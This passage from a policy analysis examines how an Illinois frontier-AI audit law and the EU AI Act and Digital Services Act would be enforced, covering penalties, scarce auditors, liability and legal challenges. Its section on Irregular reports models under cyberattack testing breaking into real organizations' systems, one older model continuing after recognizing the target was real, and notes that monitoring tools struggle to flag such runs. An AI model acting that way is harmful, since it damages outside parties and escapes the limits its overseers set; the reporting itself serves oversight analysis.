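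Suppose a developer of this size has promised a novice trial before every major release, and skipping it would let the company release a model one week sooner. If the model raises revenue by 1%, the extra week brings in about $9 million. The Illinois penalty would not deter the company even if the company were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would deter it even if the chance of being caught were only 1%, since 1% of $1.4 billion is $14 million.

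The developer might also face penalties in other states for breaking its framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximums of $1 million in California and $3 million in New York for a repeat violation. Adding Illinois's $3 million brings the maximum total to $7 million, which is still less than the week was worth.

The Illinois penalty works better against a developer that doesn't hire an auditor. The attorney general would notice the missing report, so the chance of being caught is close to 100%. If an audit costs $1 million, a developer that skips it would save nothing in the first year and lose $2 million in each later year. But a developer that expected to lose a $100 million contract over a bad report would still be better off paying the penalty.

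The Act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer skipped the same trial before six releases, the attorney general could claim $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other five, or $16 million in all. The developer would reply that it had broken one promise, or that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalized an earlier one. The legislature could settle this by making each release a separate violation, but penalties set as a percentage of revenue would keep up better with such fast-growing companies.

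### Investors, insurers and the Pentagon

Other laws may deter a developer more than the Illinois Act does. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle federal charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. An AI developer that told investors it had completed all its safety tests would run a similar risk if an audit report listed one it had skipped. Investors can also sue for their own losses, but they have to show that the false statement mattered to them, and many would rather have an earlier release than a completed test.

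Insurers could reward careful developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the careless one more. So far, some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by refusing to cover any harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require the developers they buy from to carry explicit coverage for AI risks. Two of the co-authors work for a company that specializes in AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but the reasoning is sound. An insurer would need more than the Illinois audit, though, because a developer with a weak framework can get a clean report.

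A government can also stop buying from a developer. OpenAI has a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), and Google, Microsoft and several others have deals with the department too. The Pentagon canceled its contract with Anthropic because the company was worried about its models being used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A developer watching this would learn that it can lose federal business by being too cautious.

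The cancellation also shows that the government can do without a developer while it has other suppliers. Officials would find it harder to drop a company over a bad audit if its model became much better than the rest at defending networks or analyzing intelligence.

### Would a developer leave Illinois?

A company that dislikes a law can threaten to stop doing business where it applies. Some companies have done so, with mixed results.

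| Company and place | Rule | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft, Austin, 2016 | Fingerprint checks on drivers | Ended service | Texas overrode the city in 2017, and both returned |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Payments to news publishers | Blocked news for about a week | The government amended its bill |
| Meta, Canada, 2023 | Payments to news publishers | Blocked news on its platforms | Canada kept the law |
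| Sony, Illinois | Consent before collecting biometric data | Did not sell its robot dog there | Illinois kept the law |

Each of these companies gave up one product or one city, but none pulled its main business out of a large market. Facebook kept operating in Illinois after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the same biometric law that kept Sony from selling its robot dog there.

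Leaving Illinois to avoid an audit would make little financial sense. The state has almost 4% of the country's population. If its residents and businesses supplied only 1% of a developer's $47 billion in revenue, the company would lose $470 million a year to save about $1 million. It would also have to cut off Illinois employees of companies based elsewhere, and its competitors would take the customers it lost. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard because it expects developers to operate in all three states as well as nationwide. A developer that left Illinois would avoid the audit, but it would still have to meet nearly all the other requirements in California and New York.

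It is unclear whether leaving Illinois would end a developer's duty to be audited. Latham & Watkins reads the Act as covering only companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. The enrolled text includes that condition in the section on disclosure statements but not in the audit clause. Still, Illinois would struggle to enforce the audit clause against a company with no business in the state.

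A developer's threat to leave would be more believable if the law let an auditor hold up a release, because the developer could then lose more by staying than by leaving. It would also be more believable from a company that had opposed the law. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, so they would find it hard to argue now that its audit is intolerable.

A long lawsuit is a cheaper way to resist. A developer with $47 billion in annual revenue could spend $10 million on lawyers, which is less than two hours of that revenue.

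### Who could do the audits

Very few outside organizations have worked closely with frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access any customer has, and just a few see models early or get other special access. Four of the better-known testers are funded in different ways, and none is a perfect fit for the Illinois audit.

| Organization | Funding | Known work for developers | Difficulty as an Illinois auditor |
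|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, an Israeli startup | Venture capital and developers as clients | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | It might have to judge its own tests |
| METR, a US nonprofit | Donations | Anthropic, OpenAI | It has little experience of auditing whole companies |
| Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm | Private company | Pre-release attacks on leading models | It is known for testing models, not management |
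| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | OpenAI and others | It is a foreign government body |

Large accounting and certification firms know how to audit but not how to test a frontier model. Latham & Watkins expects the Act's rules on competence and independence to significantly reduce the number of eligible auditors in the short term. It suggests that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits could learn the other skills they need by 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a practice audit before audits become mandatory, which would also train auditors.

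Irregular shows how much an evaluator can depend on this small group of companies. Four of the five developers that the Illinois duty would probably cover have used it. It has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million, according to *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* in The Indian Express. One of its main investors, Sequoia Capital, has also invested in OpenAI. The Act's rule on financial interests does not mention investors that own part of both the auditor and the developer.

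Five developers are also a very small market for auditors. If two audit firms divided the developers between them, one would have at most two clients, and losing one could cost it half or more of its income from these audits. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as warnings that an auditor earning most of its money from a few large clients is poorly placed to confront them.

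### One error at Irregular

In the spring of 2026, a configuration error at Irregular affected four developers. The company was testing how well their models could carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the error gave them access, and some broke into the systems of real organizations.

Anthropic discovered the problem in July through a review of 141,006 test runs, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Six of the runs had led to break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic had noticed at the time, and neither had the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach.

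An ordinary audit would probably have missed these six runs. An auditor who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. A developer that knows this has less reason to fear that an audit will find rare failures. Automated searches of every log would raise the odds, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitoring tools struggle with such logs because a model looks like an attacker even when it is doing its assigned task.

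Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete such evaluations. These short deadlines are a reason to set minimum testing times in developers' frameworks, where an auditor could check them.

The four developers disclosed their incidents separately, Anthropic on July 30, OpenAI and Meta in early August, and Google in mid-September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, their shared vendor, had told them in late July. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had waited for its customers' announcements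 before publishing its own account. This is normal for a contractor but would be unacceptable for an auditor that is supposed to inform the public.

Constantin argues that the incidents are better evidence of one supplier's mistake than of four developers losing control of their models. She is right about how the models got online, but the models also differed in how they behaved once there. Anthropic found that an older model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, while a newer one stopped.

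Irregular does not seem to have lost business. OpenAI (2026) said it looked forward to continuing the partnership. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, co-founder Omer Nevo claimed that no client had left and that relationships had grown stronger, though he has an obvious reason to say so. The developers may also have had good reasons to stay, because Irregular fixed the error quickly and Anthropic accepted part of the blame. But they had few other evaluators to turn to, and outsiders cannot know how much that mattered.

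Government testers can make mistakes too. OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which models tested by AISI went beyond the permitted systems. AISI detected the activity through its monitoring three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

Under the Illinois Act, a developer would probably not have had to report any of these break-ins as a critical safety incident. The definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, with one exception for models that deceive their developer. An auditor could report the failure only if it violated a promise in the developer's framework, such as one to isolate dangerous tests from the internet. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests another useful promise, that an evaluator will keep records that let a client find out months later whether a faulty setup affected its tests.

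### The auditor too scarce to punish

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with about 85,000 employees, when its client Enron collapsed. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron as a federal investigation approached. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The judge fined Andersen $500,000, a small sum for a firm of that size. But clients had been leaving since before the trial, and because a convicted firm could not audit listed companies, Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

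A few months after the Supreme Court's ruling, KPMG, one of the four large firms that remained, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in taxes. Prosecutors charged some of its former partners but let the firm pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor instead of putting it on trial. Fear of losing another large firm may have been one reason for the leniency. Prosecutors had just seen that an indictment could destroy an accounting firm, and many large companies would have struggled to find a new auditor among the other three. Other possible reasons are that KPMG had cooperated and that the fraud concerned tax advice rather than audits. KPMG also kept its audit business after the later scandal over the secret inspection lists.

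AI auditors will be scarcer still. If Illinois had three and barred one for filing a false report, that firm's clients would have to turn to the other two, which might have conflicts of interest or no free staff. If neither could take a developer on, the state would have to excuse that developer from the audit or penalize it for missing an audit that the state's own decision had prevented.

Smaller penalties avoid this problem. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients of public importance, but let it keep its existing ones. If the Act allowed it, Illinois could do the same, or could bar the lead auditor, who has to sign the report, and leave the firm in business. The Act currently contains no penalty for auditors.

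### Liability, insurance and public money

A legislature could instead let people who were harmed by a bad audit sue the auditor. Their claim under existing law is uncertain. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on an accounting firm's report that a rubber importer was solvent. New York's highest court held that the firm was not liable to the lender for negligence, although it could be liable for fraud. The court feared that one careless mistake could otherwise expose accountants to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. Courts are more willing to hold inspectors liable for physical injuries, so the victims of an attack might do better than a lender. They would still have to prove that a proper audit would have prevented the attack.

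Unlimited liability would not deter a small auditor much more than moderate liability, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. The Illinois definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion in property damage, more than 12 times what Irregular has raised. Fear of ruin might also keep good firms out of the market, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues also favor some legal protection, but only for auditors who follow established best practices.

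Illinois could cap an auditor's liability for honest mistakes at several times the audit fee, require insurance up to the cap, and remove the cap for deliberate falsehoods. Insurers would then have their own reason to check how auditors work, although few may want to sell such policies at first. German law already caps what auditors owe for ordinary negligence but not for intentional breaches.

The state could make auditors less scarce by paying for training or by helping several university laboratories and audit firms meet the Act's standard of competence. It could also maintain a small public team to take over audits when officials suspend a private firm. Even if the state rarely used this team, having it would make the threat of suspension credible. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can attract and keep enough experts to do most audits, but a reserve team for five developers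 would need far fewer people.

### What the attorney general can afford

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties. A case against a developer that took five lawyers and two technical experts two years, at $250,000 per person per year, would cost $3.5 million, more than the maximum penalty for a repeat violation. The penalty would go into a fund for the attorney general's office, but developers' fees under the Act go to the emergency management agency, and no clause reserves a share for enforcement in court.

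States have recovered much more from technology companies. In 2024 Texas, which had hired outside lawyers, settled facial recognition claims against Meta for $1.4 billion. The Texas law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta had millions of users in the state. Few outside lawyers would spend years suing a frontier developer for a share of $3 million.

The Illinois attorney general could also use the state's consumer fraud statute, because the Act preserves remedies under other laws. That statute allows a penalty of up to $50,000 per violation if a company intended to defraud. If a court treated each customer who relied on a false safety claim as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would exceed $3 million with 61 customers. The court could also order the company to stop making the claim. But intent is difficult to prove, and a developer that skipped a test without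 lying to customers about it would face only the Act's own penalties.

Employees could make such cases cheaper by bringing evidence. The Act protects safety staff who report violations and lets them use an existing state hotline, but it pays them nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A 30% share of the maximum Illinois penalty would be only $900,000, which might not tempt an engineer whose shares in the company are worth several million dollars.

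## How the European Union's approach differs

The European Union's rules for frontier models are enforced directly by its executive, the European Commission, rather than by a state attorney general with a small budget. The Commission can test the models itself and impose large fines. The EU's AI Act does not make developers hire an auditor every year, but the EU does require yearly audits of large online platforms. The first of those audits give Illinois some idea of what to expect.

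### From the AI Act to the code of practice

The AI Act's strictest model rules cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can then argue that the model is not capable enough to belong in the group.

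artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties. The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. None of these duties requires an outside evaluator.

That requirement comes from a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Until a European standard exists, developers may follow the code to show that they meet the four duties. An early draft, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, included a promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no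 qualified assessor.

The final text is close to that proposal but has a second exception. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test a model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, and the model must score no higher than the earlier one on current benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless gains. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, because developers build flagships to score higher.

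A developer may also go without outside evaluators if it searched early for a qualified one, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, developers could use this exception often.

Unlike the Illinois auditor, these evaluators test the model themselves. The code calls for developers to give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Irregular says it usually gets 48 to 72 hours, although three of its clients, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed the code. Appendix 3.5 does not require evaluators to check whether a developer kept the promises in its framework. The public may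 see only a summary of the results.

### Who signed and what refusing costs

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was among the early signatories.

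Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta later signed another European code, described in Bug.hr's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, but it covers the labeling of AI-generated content, not safety testing.

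Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code says that a company that does not sign must prove compliance by other means, such as comparing its own measures with those in the code. It can also expect more requests for information and access to its models. Signatories may get smaller fines because the Commission has to take their commitments into account. Meta could still argue that its internal tests are enough, but it would have to explain why it needs no outside evaluators when its competitors use them.

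*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU's code of practice. Meta's refusal shows that companies do have a choice, and signatories can withdraw at any time. But unlike the White House Accord, the code is backed by legal duties, which still apply to companies that withdraw.

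### When the Commission tests a model itself

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission still prefers to start with informal talks, which its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office used some of them to ask about independent outside evaluations. It dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24.

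If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may, when it evaluates a model, demand the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. It may appoint outside experts, and the developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These rules remove the incentive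 to hire a lenient examiner, but the independence criteria also count against the evaluators with the most recent experience. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

The Commission could therefore act against the developer that passes its Illinois audit by faithfully holding two-day red-teaming sessions. It could test the model for a month and, if it found that the model gave novices real help with a weapon, require stronger safeguards or ask the developer to withdraw it. If the developer refused access, it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act.

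It is less clear whether the Commission can act before a model is on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Many of those break-ins happened during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Illinois has less difficulty because its Act expressly covers risks from models a company uses only internally.

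### Yearly audits of online platforms

The closest working example of a compulsory yearly audit is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under the DSA, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, such as assessing the risks their services create. Article 37 requires each one to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

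On paper, these audits are stronger than those in Illinois. The platform still chooses its own auditor, but the auditor can enter the platform's premises, see all relevant data and ask questions that the company must answer. The auditor may not sell services related to the audited matters to the platform for 12 months before or after the audit, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform may remove confidential passages from the published report, but the Commission and a national regulator receive the full text. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to explain in a report how it will make them or why it won't.

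The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Google and Meta, and KPMG auditing TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller firm that specializes in AI. Many of the overall verdicts were negative, but a single failed duty is enough to make an overall verdict negative. Still, auditors whom the platforms had picked and paid reported failures in public, which the pollution auditors in Gujarat rarely did under the old system.

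Before these audits began, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the few* (2021) that a handful of rich platforms could gain too much influence over their auditors. Once the reports appeared, critics complained that auditors often used the platform's own benchmarks where the law was vague, and that different firms' reports were hard to compare. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports were least informative about the most disputed duties.

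In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine for breaking the DSA's rules. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, before the first audits were due, so an audit did not prompt the case. Audit reports may help the Commission choose later cases, but they have not replaced its own investigators.

### Arguments a developer could use in Europe

A developer usually cannot sue to annul the AI Act. EU treaties let a company challenge legislation directly only within about two months, and only if the law concerns it individually, which a general law rarely does. The company normally has to wait for a decision addressed to it, such as a fine, and then argue that the law behind the decision is invalid. It can sometimes bring its challenge before the EU's judges sooner through a national court. Several of the arguments available in the United States are not available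 in the EU.

| American argument | Nearest European argument |
|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Freedom of expression, which leaves more room for commercial disclosure rules |
| Unreasonable search or taking of property | Rights to privacy, property and business secrets |
| Private delegation | The *Meroni* doctrine |
| Burden on interstate commerce | None, because one EU law applies in every member state |
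| The President's power to dismiss officials | None |
| Right to a jury | None, but EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The main European argument against an audit mandate is proportionality. A measure must be suited to its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose an excessive burden. On complex technical subjects, the courts give EU legislators wide latitude and generally intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, but that protection is limited. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld an EU rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to share short clips with competitors for almost nothing.

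Amazon relied on the same freedom when it challenged its designation as a very large platform, which requires it to undergo a yearly audit. In November 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected the challenge. It accepted that the extra duties could be costly and disruptive but found that the risks such platforms pose justified them. A similar audit duty for frontier developers would probably survive a legal challenge too.

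Proportionality is a more useful argument against a particular demand. If the Commission asked for a developer's weights to run a novice trial, the developer could reply that ordinary model access would be enough. The implementing regulation supports that reply because it requires access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

A developer cannot withhold files from the Commission because they contain trade secrets, but the Commission is limited in what it may pass on. In a case that could end in a fine, the Commission may disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. If the developer objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least a week before disclosing the information, which gives the developer time to ask a judge to intervene.

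The European rule on delegation comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel market had let private bodies manage a fund that subsidized scrap iron, and an Italian steelmaker challenged the payments it was told to make. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under its close supervision, and not wide discretion over policy. The AI Act is fairly safe from a challenge under this rule because the Commission's experts test models but cannot fine anyone or order a model off the market. A law that let private evaluators block a release would be much more vulnerable.

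### What Meta and TikTok won

Large technology companies have had more success with arguments about procedure. The DSA makes the largest platforms pay a yearly fee toward the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The fee depends partly on each service's number of users. Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 fees and won in the General Court on September 10, 2025.

The court held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The Commission had instead set it out in the decisions it sent to the companies. The court did not object to the fee itself, and it left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. Either side could appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

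A developer could similarly argue that the Commission gave itself a new power in the AI Act's implementing regulation. Article 5 of the regulation lets the Commission urgently keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, but the provisions of the Act that authorize the regulation mention only arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. The Commission would answer that the Act already lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only adds a faster procedure. If the developer won, EU legislators could add the power to the Act itself, and the rest of the scheme would stay in force.

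### Late standards and postponed duties

Delay has damaged the AI Act more than lawsuits have. The Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, and it relies on detailed European standards that specify how companies can comply. In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

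In July 2025, The Decoder reported in *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* that Mistral and other European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the Act and that the Commission had declined. By November, the Commission was proposing to delay the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, saying that consultations that year had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. National Law Review reports that the new dates are December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

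The EU's duties for frontier models began on time in August 2025 while its high-risk duties slipped, although both lack a European standard. The frontier duties probably stayed on schedule because a temporary code of practice gave developers something to follow. This is evidence against the trade groups' position that Illinois should wait for audit standards. The EU did build in some delay from the start. The Commission could not fine developers for the first year, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

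EU law is therefore harder to strike down than a comparable American law, and easier to postpone than an act of Congress. The Commission proposes a change, and the Parliament and the member governments can adopt it without needing 60 votes in a senate or a president's signature. A single amendment can delay the duty in all 27 countries. The difference from Illinois is smaller, since its General Assembly can also postpone the audit duty by an ordinary vote.

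The Commission can also delay without changing the law, by continuing informal talks and never starting an evaluation. American trade pressure could give it a reason to do so. A yearly audit is less exposed to such delay because the developer has to hire an auditor whether or not any official wants to open a case.
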